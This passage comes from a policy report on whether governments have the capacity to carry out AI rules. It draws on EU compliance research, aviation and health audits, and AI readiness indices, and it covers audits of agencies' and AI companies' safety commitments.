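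Evidence from countries that were trying to join the EU partly answers this concern. Hille and Knill studied how well 13 candidate countries brought domestic policy into line with EU standards from 1999 to 2003. Candidates with stronger and more effective bureaucracies did better. The number of political actors able to block a change, which many theories treat as decisive, made no detectable difference. All the candidates wanted membership and had to meet similar demands, so political will probably varied less than usual, which makes an effect of capacity easier to see. But few governments will ever have as strong a reason to carry out an AI agreement as these countries had to meet EU standards.

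Mbaye (2010) examined nearly 40 years of EU infringements and also found that structural difficulties within member states hindered compliance. She found that court proceedings could overcome a lack of political will, but a court can't supply the officials needed to carry out its ruling.

Efficient officials can also work against a rule. The EU's Services Directive of 2006, which opened national markets to service companies from other member states, met strong opposition from unions and trade associations. In countries where these opponents had enough support, an efficient administration could use its skill to limit the directive's effect. The American legal unit that found ways to permit missile-defence tests had done much the same.

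Börzel's book extends the data to 2017 and adds the politicisation of EU law as a third factor. Finke's review, *Why Noncompliance?*, reports the same pattern for power and bureaucracy and, more surprisingly, that states with EU-friendly publics complied less. Börzel's explanation is that governments with Eurosceptic voters win concessions while a law is being negotiated, so they have less reason to break it later.

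The book also finds that members broke new directives more often than amendments to existing ones, and had more trouble with rules that correct markets, such as environmental and health rules. Much of the improvement in compliance since the mid-1990s came from a growing share of simpler and more familiar legislation. The AI Act is new, complicated and meant to correct a market, so compliance with it may be worse than the EU's generally good record suggests. Members were less likely to break laws that the Commission adopted itself under delegated powers, which might be a reason to leave technical AI rules to officials. However, Finke warns that avoiding public argument in this way harms democracy.

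### Aviation audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, relies on national authorities to license pilots, certify aircraft and inspect airlines. Since 1999 it has audited those authorities under a programme that covers all its member states. This makes ICAO one of the closest existing models for an international body that would check whether national AI regulators can do their job.

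ICAO's auditors use several hundred standard questions on subjects such as airline operations, airworthiness, air traffic services and accident investigation. The questions cover eight "critical elements" of safety oversight. Some concern legal powers, including aviation law and detailed regulations. Others concern capacity, including qualified technical staff, guidance for inspectors, surveillance of airlines and the ability to resolve safety problems. The "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions that the state answers satisfactorily:

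effective implementation = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A hypothetical state with satisfactory answers to 420 of 600 applicable questions would score 70 percent. Another state could get the same score with excellent inspectors but outdated laws, and a third with modern laws but hardly any inspectors. The overall score would not show this difference, so a study of capacity should use the separate results for staff and surveillance.

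Accident rates are a poor test of the score in any one country, because accidents are rare. Suppose a country's airlines make 25,000 flights a year, with a risk of two serious accidents per million flights. The country can expect one serious accident every 20 years. If bad oversight doubled the risk, the country could expect one every 10 years. Over five years, it would probably have no serious accidents in either case, with a chance of about 78 percent under good oversight and 61 percent under bad oversight.

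Researchers can pool data from many countries to get enough accidents to study, but those countries differ in other ways that affect safety. Richer states tend to have better-funded authorities, newer aircraft and better airports, so they could have fewer accidents even if their inspections had no effect. Comparing the same state before and after an audit would be more convincing, especially if its airlines' equipment and routes stayed much the same. Minor faults and near misses would provide more data than crashes, but an authority that improves its reporting will record more of them.

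### Health preparedness and COVID-19

Under the International Health Regulations, which require almost every state to prepare for and report outbreaks, governments grade their own preparedness each year. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that experts routinely question these self-assessments because governments can manipulate them. The World Health Organization introduced Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts take part, to address the problem. But these evaluations are voluntary, as is a newer peer review system that is still being piloted, so a government that expects a bad result can decline to take part.

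The Global Health Security Index, which American researchers first published in October 2019, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100. It uses public information, so it does not depend on governments' consent. The scores cover each country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its adherence to international norms and its wider political and economic risks. The United States ranked first in 2019 but then reported more COVID-19 deaths than any other country. Early comparisons between countries often found that those with higher scores had reported more deaths per head, or found no relation between the two.

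Such comparisons are easy to misread because COVID-19 was much more dangerous to old people and many poor countries failed to count their dead. The invented example below shows how these two problems can reverse a result.

| | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population that is old | 20% | 5% |
| Deaths per 100,000 old people | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Deaths per 100,000 younger people | 50 | 100 |
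| Deaths per 100,000 people overall | 240 | 195 |
| Share of deaths recorded | 100% | 50% |
| Reported deaths per 100,000 people | 240 | 98 |

The unprepared country has twice the prepared country's death rate in both age groups, but its overall rate is lower because its population is younger. If it also fails to record half of its deaths, its reported rate is less than half that of the prepared country. A researcher who used only the reported figures would conclude that preparedness increases deaths.

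Later analyses reduced both problems by adjusting for age and using estimates of excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times). This made the idea that preparedness caused harm far less credible. Researchers still disagree about how well the scores predicted lower mortality, and results depend partly on the period and the measure of deaths. Estimates of excess deaths are also least certain in countries with poor records, which tend to have low preparedness scores.

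Political will may also explain why some high scorers did worse than expected. The index measured what a health system could do in an outbreak, not whether the government would use that capacity or whether citizens would cooperate. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* says that some states refused to share data, drugs and vaccines in past emergencies. A laboratory that can identify a virus quickly is of little use to other countries if its government withholds the result.

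### Money laundering: two grades for each country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, grades countries' rules separately from their results. Its evaluators grade technical compliance with 40 recommendations, most of which concern laws, powers and institutions, and effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as whether investigators detect and prosecute money laundering. A country that requires banks to report suspicious payments can do well on compliance but badly on effectiveness if its financial intelligence unit can't read the reports it receives.

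This separation is useful, but the effectiveness grades are evaluators' judgements, not direct measures of how much money criminals laundered, which nobody knows. A country with many prosecutions may have capable investigators, a lot of crime, or both. The grades are therefore more reliable as evidence that a law has had little practical effect than as evidence of how much crime a government has prevented.

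### Applying the evidence to AI

The EU studies support the claim that administrative capacity improves compliance in both powerful and weak states. But they measure the capacity of governments that must comply with rules, whereas the AI Office's staff enforce rules on rich, technically skilled companies. The studies are therefore more relevant to the national authorities that must carry out the rest of the AI Act than to the Office's dealings with frontier developers.

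Another obstacle is that few states host frontier AI developers. A comparison of 13 or 27 countries can show an average relationship, but the safety of frontier models may depend mainly on the United States and China. Both are powerful, and in the EU powerful states complied least. A score based on how many countries join an agreement would not reflect this.

*The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes* uses a better method for environmental treaties, weighting membership by the economic output of the states that have ratified. The Convention on Biological Diversity scores only 0.714 out of 1, partly because the United States has not ratified it. An equivalent score for AI should probably weight states by computing power or by the developers they host. The model also counts budgets, secretariats, scientific bodies and enforcement mechanisms as parts of an institution's capacity.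 To measure what money and staff achieve, researchers would have to separate them from legal powers.

Technical change limits how far the aviation model in particular can be applied to AI. ICAO can ask every authority the same questions because the basic tasks of licensing pilots and inspecting aircraft change slowly. A questionnaire about AI testing could be obsolete before auditors had visited every country. Questions about an authority's ability to adapt would stay relevant for longer, such as how quickly it can hire specialists, get access to a new model and replace a test that no longer works.

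The most serious difference may be that private companies control the information. A national AI regulator could score well on staff, budget and laws and still know only what developers choose to tell it. The weakness of self-assessment under the health regulations would then affect both the companies' reports to the regulator and the regulator's reports to an international body. An auditor could check for this by choosing a few recent model releases and comparing the regulator's files with the developers' test records. This would require the regulator's consent and legal access to the companies.

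## Indicators of AI governance capacity

Consultants, research centres and international organisations publish composite AI indices, which combine many indicators into one score for each country. Few of these indices are designed to measure whether a government can carry out a safety measure, so a high rank may reflect a rich economy, a busy AI industry or a well-written strategy. AI regulation has no equivalent of ICAO's audits, which assess how well states oversee aviation safety.

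### What goes into the scores

The Government AI Readiness Index, produced by the British consultancy Oxford Insights, has the widest coverage of the main indices. The 2025 edition scores 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion (mainly the AI industry and its skilled workers), and resilience (Iida, Rahim et al., 2026). Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while this one measures how far it can use AI to benefit the public. Oxford Insights' researchers do the scoring, and the firm invites governments to submit evidence. It also supports governments in their work on AI, so some of the countries it ranks may be its clients.

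*The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) reports that the 2024 edition gave every pillar equal weight. The 2025 edition evidently weights them unequally, since it ranks Germany sixth and Australia ninth, although a simple average of the pillar scores would put Australia (79.6) ahead of Germany (78.6).

The Global Index on Responsible AI covers 135 countries and starts from human rights. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, describe how a network of more than 160 researchers and reviewers gathered public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. Researchers in each country looked for laws, strategies, government programmes and civil society projects, and reviewers checked their coding. The AI policy pillar, worth 60 percent of the score, covers 17 topics such as children's rights, public procurement and safety. The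 work of civil society organisations is worth 10 percent. Enabling conditions, worth 30 percent, come from existing international data on matters such as cybersecurity and the rule of law. A penalty then lowers the score of governments that use AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring:

score = (0.6 × AI policy + 0.1 × civil society + 0.3 × enabling conditions) × penalty

A hypothetical country that scores 50 for AI policy, 20 for civil society and 70 for enabling conditions has a raw score of 53, the sum of its weighted pillar scores (30 + 2 + 21). One documented case of unacceptable use multiplies the raw score by 0.96, reducing it to 50.9. Four or more cases bring the largest penalty, a multiplier of 0.9, which reduces it to 47.7. The index's core team set the weights by dividing 100 points among the pillars, so the weights reflect that team's view of what matters.

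The AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) covers 174 countries. According to Puerta Pereira, it is a simple average of four parts: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. The data come from eight organisations, including the World Bank and the World Economic Forum, and some come from perception surveys. The indicators include fixed telephone lines, the reliability of the post and average tariffs. The part on regulation combines a measure of how well the law adapts to digital business models with general measures of government effectiveness and accountability.

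The AGILE Index is narrower. Its 2025 edition rates 40 countries, up from 14 in the first edition, on 43 indicators grouped into four pillars. The ratings draw on policy documents and other evidence.

Some assessments depend on the cooperation of the governments they assess. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, carries out its readiness assessment with each government and publishes a country report instead of a ranking. The OECD surveys central governments to score how well they are prepared to use AI, according to its *Adopting and governing AI in government*. The 2025 edition has no data for the United States or Germany, because neither took part.

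### Why the United States ranks both first and 27th

The United States ranks first in the Oxford Insights index and 27th in the Global Index on Responsible AI. Its lead in the Oxford Insights index comes largely from industry. It scores 91.8 for AI infrastructure and 88.2 for development and diffusion, while China, second in both, scores 78.4 and 74.7. The responsible AI index has no pillar for data centres or AI companies. On the Oxford Insights governance pillar alone, the United States would also rank 27th, with a score of 82.5. The exact match is a coincidence, since the two indices cover different sets of countries, but the similar ranks suggest that the AI industry explains much of the difference between the country's overall positions.

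Counting rules explain some of the rest. The responsible AI index counts only national or federal policies, so state laws add nothing to the American score. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, a yearly review from India's Takshashila Institution, reports that at least 27 American states passed more than 70 AI laws in 2025, while the Trump administration rolled back most Biden-era safety rules. EU members, by contrast, can get credit for the EU's AI Act as their own law, and 16 of the 26 countries above the United States are EU members. Slovenia ranks eighth partly because of the AI Act, though the European Commission enforces the act for frontier models.

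Neither rank would help an official find out whether the American centre could test a dangerous model next month.

### Ability, wealth or paperwork

The Oxford Insights index gives Egypt, Serbia, Britain and Australia the maximum score of 100 for policy capacity, and Switzerland 39. This pillar of the index covers a government's vision for AI, the resources it commits and its international cooperation. The gap between Egypt and Switzerland probably owes more to Egypt's recent AI strategy than to any difference in how well their officials carry out policy.

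Two other pillars, "public sector adoption" and "development and diffusion", give a country a higher score for using or producing more AI. A ministry could raise its country's score by buying chatbots, even if it got no better at checking whether they are safe. The IMF index tends to favour richer countries because they usually have more internet users, more research spending and better-educated workers. These advantages make it easier for a government to hire model testers, but they are not evidence that it has done so.

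The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to measuring implementation, because its researchers look for the bodies, budgets and monitoring plans behind a policy, and for programmes that put it into effect. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence of implementation in 55 percent of the cases where a country had an active policy, and in 45 percent of such cases in the Global South.

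But any such index relies on public evidence, so the American testing centre's work became harder to count when administration officials told it to stop publishing its assessments, even though its staff kept testing. The index also covers national policies and does not assess AI systems or companies directly. Safety and security is one of four policy topics in one of five equally weighted dimensions, so it contributes only 3 percent of the raw score (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25). Removing the indicator for a country's share of low-carbon energy changes the ranks more than removing any other indicator.

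The Takshashila Institution comes much closer to measuring state capacity. It scores the money, institutions and skilled people that a government is putting in place to enforce its AI rules, but covers only the United States, the EU, China and India. The Institution assigns the scores itself, on a scale from 0 to 10, and acknowledges that the comparison is partly subjective.

These indices would probably agree more if they all measured one underlying ability. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven AI readiness indices that found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 percent. China ranks 42nd in the responsible AI index, eighth in the Oxford Insights index and, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026), second in a governance index unveiled at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Iida and colleagues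 think their index understates China's capabilities, because outsiders can see little of what its government does.

Albayaydh and Flechais raise another problem in their study of a national cybersecurity maturity model, which assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors hold workshops with officials, companies and civil society groups, and grade the country's institutions on what they hear. A country can get a good grade for running an awareness campaign even if it reached few people. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but a domestic worker there may not know that the living room camera is sending pictures to someone else's phone. With frontier AI, the concern is the gap between the institution and the developer, because an index can record that a country has a testing institute without showing whether any company gives it a model to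 test.

A good test of validity would compare the scores with outcomes, as researchers did for health preparedness after COVID-19. The statistical audit of the responsible AI index instead tested how much the ranks changed under 47 combinations of methods. In the narrower set of methods that Adeleke and colleagues use for reporting, Britain's rank varies only from 6th to 11th and the American rank from 21st to 33rd, but China's varies from 40th to 72nd. A stable rank can still be a poor guide to safety. Because developers sell much the same models everywhere, it would be easier to compare the scores with what public bodies do, such as how soon they learn of incidents, than with how much harm each country suffers.

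Averaging is also a poor fit for work that proceeds in steps. In the earlier four-step example, a rule changed conduct in only 10 percent of cases because expert judgement was weak, although the other three steps always succeeded. An index that averaged the four steps would give the authority 77.5 out of 100. Adeleke and colleagues tried geometric averages, which give less credit to countries with very uneven scores, and this choice changed the ranks more than any other.

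### Direct indicators

A more direct approach is to measure a public body's resources for safety work and its performance. Useful indicators of resources are technical staff, budget, secure computing, access to unreleased models and legal powers. Indicators of performance include the time from an incident to official notice, the share of frontier releases the body tests and the share of its recommendations that developers act on.

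These need definitions strict enough for two agencies to count in the same way:

- Technical staff should mean people who can design and run evaluations, so lawyers and press officers belong in a separate count.
- Budget should mean money spent in a given year, with computing costs shown separately from salaries.
- Secure computing should mean machines on which the agency can run a developer's model with little risk of theft. An agency without them has to test on the developer's systems, where the developer may be able to see what it is looking for.
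- Access should record how many days the testers had before release and whether they could switch off the model's safeguards.
- Legal powers should list what the agency can demand and how often it has done so.
- Time to official notice needs a starting point, which could be the incident itself or the developer's discovery of it.
- The share of releases tested needs an agreed list of frontier releases, including models that the agency never saw.
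- Recommendations acted on should count only changes that somebody has checked.

Staff, funding and computing resources are measures of an agency's capacity. Access to AI models is harder to interpret, because a developer may grant it to an agency that has no right to demand it. Indicators of completed work depend on legal powers and political will as well as capacity, so they aren't measures of capacity alone.

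*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) summarises a taxonomy by Reuel, Bucknall and co-authors that divides technical AI governance into six subareas. The table compares these subareas with the direct indicators to help find what this list leaves out.

| Subarea | Meaning | Direct indicators | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems' properties, risks and wider effects | Technical staff, share of releases tested | Quality of the tests |
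| Access | Being able to use AI systems and obtain data about them without undue harm to privacy | Access to unreleased models, legal powers | Access to models that companies use only internally |
| Verification | Checking claims about a system's development, behavior, capabilities or safety | None | Share of developers' safety claims that the agency has reproduced |
| Security | Protecting parts of AI systems from unauthorised access, use or tampering | Secure computing | Ability to inspect developers' own security |
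| Operationalisation | Turning governance methods into institutional practice | Recommendations acted on | Time from a test result to a decision |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Following AI development, use and effects as they change | Time from incident to notice | Knowledge of which AI systems ministries depend on |

The lack of an indicator for verification is the most serious gap, because an authority that can't check developers' claims has to trust them. Published research can be lopsided in the same way. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 records of papers for evaluations of AI in foreign policy and found only 12, which deal overwhelmingly with assessment.

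### Figures for nine jurisdictions

The table below gives the available figures for the bodies that test or oversee frontier models. Most come from veda.ng, a personal blog that compiled them in August 2026 from official pages, think-tank estimates and other write-ups. The Australian figure comes from hey.paris, also a personal blog. The figures are good enough to show rough differences in size, but budget planning would require checking them against official accounts. The money column lists allocations, requests and promises, and confirmed spending is unknown for all nine bodies.

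| Jurisdiction | Staff | Money allocated, requested or promised | Body's power to compel developers | Access to unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Over 100 technical staff (August 2026) | About £50 million a year (October 2024 estimate) | None | Voluntary |
| US | Unknown | About $15 million for fiscal 2026 (August 2025 estimate); $27 million requested for fiscal 2027 | None | Voluntary, with agreements signed in 2024 |
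| EU | Over 125 in the whole AI Office (August 2026) | €46.5 million for setting up (2024) | Documents, model access, corrective orders and fines (since August 2026) | Can demand access for evaluation; use before release unknown |
| Japan | About 23 (date unknown) | Amount unknown; government has promised to double it | None | Unknown |
| Canada | Unknown | C$50 million promised (2024) | None | Unknown |
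| Singapore | Unknown | S$10 million a year (date unknown) | None | Unknown |
| Australia | Unknown | A$29.9 million promised (November 2025) | None | Unknown |
| India | Unknown | ₹204.6 million ceiling for safe and trusted AI (date unknown) | None | Unknown |
| China | Unknown | Unknown | Binding rules on public generative AI services (since 2023); testing body's powers unknown | Unknown |

Staff figures exist for only three of the nine, and they do not count the same thing. Researchers therefore can't use them to test whether better-staffed countries get better safety results.

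Even the British figures may be unreliable. Hey.paris puts the institute's technical staff at over 30, perhaps because it used an older source. Veda.ng gives a budget of about £50 million a year and a total of £100 million up to 2030, but spending at that rate would use up the total in two years.

A large national AI budget can include little money for safety. India's spending ceiling for safe and trusted AI is about 0.2 percent of its national AI programme. South Korea, which is not in the table, set aside 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, but veda.ng points out that this is industrial policy and does not show the running costs of the country's safety institute.

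### How indicators mislead

A total headcount can make an agency look more skilled than it is. The EU AI Office has more than 125 staff, but its AI safety team has only 38. Two agencies with 38 technical staff each could also differ greatly if one can design a new test for cyberattack skills and the other can only run tests that developers have already seen. Vacancies, staff turnover and an outside review of a few finished evaluations would be better indicators of an agency's capacity than its total headcount.

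Membership of an international network is even weaker evidence of capacity, because a government can sign a joint statement without hiring anyone to test AI systems. Kenya, the only country in sub-Saharan Africa that belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, scores 70.7 for resilience in the Oxford Insights index, ahead of Canada and the Netherlands. Membership may have helped its score.

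A country's rank in an AI readiness index can change even when nothing in the country has. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*, reported in December that the Philippines ranked 49th and China sixth. Oxford Insights then found errors in its data, and its corrected January edition ranked the Philippines 43rd and China eighth. China had ranked 23rd in 2024, but its rise does not measure a year's progress because Oxford Insights changed the index's central question and pillars after the 2024 edition.

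Scores based on governments' own answers have the same weakness as self-assessment under the health regulations. Outside researchers avoid that problem but depend on what governments publish, so their scores can reflect openness and good public relations as much as ability.

Once an indicator becomes a target, people find easy ways to meet it. By 2026, about 126 of the 135 governments in the responsible AI index had made some kind of commitment. In a foreword to the report by Adams and colleagues, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, warns that this can weaken the pressure to turn commitments into protection. A testing agency could likewise test 100 percent of frontier releases by spending one day on each. It could also raise the share of its recommendations that developers adopt by asking for changes they were already planning.

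Average time to official notice can make a more effective agency look worse. Suppose developers report four incidents to one agency, each 5 days after it happened. A second agency receives the same four reports, and its analysts also discover two incidents that developers had not disclosed, 60 days after they happened. The second agency knows about more incidents, but its average delay is about 23 days, compared with 5 for the first. Publishing the number of incidents each agency discovered itself alongside its average delay would correct this impression. The share of releases tested also needs to be published with a second figure, such as the number of working days testers spent on each model.

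## Audits of whether AI commitments and rules were carried out

Readiness indices mostly record what a government has set up. Several groups of researchers have checked, item by item, whether American federal agencies, EU member states and AI companies carried out their duties or promises. These audits come closer to measuring implementation than the indices do, but they rarely measure the capacity of the bodies they check, so the reasons for any failures are debatable.

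### American federal agencies

*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023) covers a 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. Lawrence, Cui and Ho identified 45 requirements in them, searched public sources in October and November 2022 for evidence of each, and marked each as implemented, not implemented or unknown. They counted work finished late as implemented and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt where the evidence was ambiguous.

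The detailed tables list 12 of 45 requirements as implemented (27 percent), 7 as not implemented and 26 as unknown. The main text gives 11 as implemented, but its figure of 27 percent matches 12. If agencies had implemented all 26 unknown requirements, the rate would be 84 percent.

Some of the unmet requirements would have built state capacity. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, missed a July 2022 deadline to create a job category for AI specialists and estimate how many AI workers each agency needed, and it had still done neither by November.

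Lawrence and colleagues also examined the plans for regulating AI that the 2019 order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish. Only 5 of the 41 agencies that probably had to publish a plan had done so, and the Department of Energy had written "None" in every part of its plan. The Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 laws that allowed it to regulate AI and four actions it was planning. Both departments would get the same mark in an audit based only on whether a plan existed.

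The 2020 order required agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI. An earlier study had found AI at 49 of the agencies and sub-agencies, and 23 of these had published no list. Customs and Border Protection disclosed some uses but left out its facial recognition system for travellers. Secrecy can't explain the omission, because the agency runs a public website about the system.

Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of technical expertise and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2 percent of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60 percent went into industry. But they did not measure expertise at each agency, and they accept that other explanations are possible. Their figures allow a crude test by agency size. Of the 125 agencies with more than 400 employees, 47 (38 percent) had published their uses of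 AI, compared with 5 of the 95 smaller agencies (5 percent). This fits the capacity explanation, although small agencies are also less likely to have any AI to report.

Stanford HAI's follow-up, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025), found much better compliance with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and its accompanying guidance. Among 35 large agencies, 86 percent had published a compliance plan or a statement about their use of AI. The researchers contrast this with the 12 percent that had published the earlier plans, but the two figures cover different documents and different groups of agencies, so the real improvement was probably smaller.

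New staff and money can hardly explain why agencies published their plans so quickly. Of the publicly named chief AI officers, 89 percent already had another senior job, and only one came from outside government. Most agencies did not ask Congress for specific AI funding for 2025. Pressure from the White House is a more likely cause. The content of the plans was less impressive. Of the 42 agencies that filed one, 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight for generative AI, and 9 explained how these would work. Two thirds named barriers to responsible use, most often a lack of money, skilled staff and technical infrastructure. Political attention seems to get plans published quickly, but carrying them out still depends on capacity.

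Political attention can also disappear quickly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, records that President Trump rescinded Biden's order, which contained over 100 requirements, the same month the follow-up came out.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) can question officials as well as read their publications. In an audit published in December 2023, GAO found that the Commerce Department and the General Services Administration had carried out the requirements it selected for review, while the White House budget office and the federal personnel office had not fully done so. Two agencies had listed uses of AI that they later decided were not AI. According to Biometric Update's *US agencies not complying with AI laws and rules*, 15 agencies had to correct or complete their lists.

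In 2025 GAO identified 94 current government-wide AI requirements and 10 groups that oversee or advise on them, according to ExecutiveGov's *New GAO Report Identifies 94 AI Requirements for Federal Agencies*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how agencies buy AI, after their use of it had reportedly more than doubled in a year. The four agencies it studied did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from their purchases. Officials said internal policies gave them no reason to do so, according to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026). If they are right, the agencies lacked incentives more than skill.

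### National authorities in the EU

The EU's AI Act gave each of the 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to name at least two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems on sale. A notifying authority approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before they go on sale.

Most states missed the deadline, according to a Commission official cited by Dataconomy. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that a majority were behind schedule one week before it, and that many had announced no choice or had not put their choice into law. The exact number that met the deadline is uncertain because the Commission was still considering some notifications.

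The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that nine states had named both authorities by 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Another 12 had named one authority, proposed a law or made an announcement, and six had named none. Other counts differ. The Machine Herald (2026), a site that publishes machine-written news, reported in April that the Commission's list showed complete entries for only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania. For the same month, Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act member state transposition status tracker* (2026) left out Latvia but included Malta and Finland.

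Naming an authority does not give it staff or powers. Member states also had to write their own rules on penalties. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025), it is unclear whether a national regulator could impose the Act's fines without these rules. Hamburg's data protection authority, by contrast, began training staff to test complex AI systems before any law had given it that job.

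The trackers record delays but not their causes, so the following comparison is only a rough check on whether the late states have weaker administrations, and not a published finding. Italy and Cyprus have long scored below Germany on the World Bank's measure of government effectiveness. Börzel and colleagues also treated Italy's bureaucracy as less efficient than Germany's in their infringement studies. Italy and Cyprus appear on both April lists, whereas Germany missed the deadline and afterwards still had only a draft law, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

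There are too few countries here to establish whether capacity determined speed, but the evidence from them doesn't support that idea. Germany's government had to consult the federal states, and its draft law divides the work between the Federal Network Agency and regulators for particular sectors, such as finance. A country with more regulators has more to negotiate. A better test of capacity would be how many complaints and inspections each authority handles once it is working.

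### Company promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test models before release, protect model weights and help users recognise AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on these commitments. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, with 13 percent.

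Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the individual scores average 17 percent, though one passage in the paper gives 22.9 percent. A low score could mean that a company has poor security or that it has good security but won't disclose details that could help thieves.

Companies scored highest on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92 percent, partly because those that produce neither got full marks. Wang and colleagues also credited companies for helpful steps even if their other actions undermined those steps. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

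The other large set of promises dates from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and four more joined later. According to Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each framework was to define the level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level.

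By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with no framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI on its devices. METR counts what companies have published and does not endorse the contents.

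In February 2025, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) used a stricter test that covered every component of the promise. It found that most of the original signatories had fallen short on at least one. xAI's draft, for example, applied only to future models that were "not currently in development", according to *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*.

Companies can also rewrite a framework after publishing it, which a count of published frameworks would not show. In July 2026, expert reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

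Those reviewers graded companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which scores nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Grades run from A+ (4.3) to F (0). The table shows the overall results and three of the six areas, with METR's record of the Seoul frameworks in the last column.

| Company | Overall score and grade | Previous grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Seoul framework published |
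|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 (D-) | D | D- | F | D | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | D- | D- | F | D | Did not sign |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | D | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D | F | F | D- | Did not sign |
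| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | None | F | F | D- | No |

xAI's results show how little the existence of a framework can mean. The index is not strictly an audit of promises, because the reviewers grade practices that a company may never have promised. Their grades also depend on their own views of good practice. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

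### Did companies do better when a public body was checking?

In the White House audit, OpenAI and Anthropic ranked highest and were the only companies to earn the point for sharing information with government. They earned it by agreeing to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Without that indicator, OpenAI would have 24 points out of 29, and Anthropic would have 23, the same as Google, which had no such agreement.

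OpenAI and Anthropic were also the only companies whose red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) covered every risk named in the commitments. This is the audit's best hint that government testing had an effect, because government testers might well persuade a company to look at risks it had ignored. However, the companies that already tested most thoroughly may also have been the most willing to give officials access, and the audit doesn't record whether the thorough testing or the access came first.

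Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that publishes guidance on safety frameworks, predicts the scores more clearly. Its six members averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. The members also build many of the most capable models, the kind the White House wrote the commitments for.

The safety index doesn't settle the question either. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI leads in risk assessment partly because it works with a range of outside testers, so cooperating with testers directly raises a company's grade. The institute also says that Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, came last although the EU leads in AI safety regulation. But the reviewers graded Mistral before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so the grade doesn't show what effect enforcement has.

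A more informative audit would compare how well one company kept its different promises. If a public body inspected the company's cyberattack tests but not the security of its model weights, and only the tests improved, the inspection would be a plausible cause.

### Why so much went undone

Vague wording explains some of the gaps. In the White House audit, two researchers scored every item independently and disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, often because the commitments were ambiguous. If people who have studied the text closely can't agree whether a company has complied, the company may sincerely believe that it has. The requirements for American agencies were also unclear. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible White House committee which agencies had to publish plans for regulating AI, and got no answer. But vagueness doesn't excuse missing a deadline to name an authority,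 create a job category or publish a framework.

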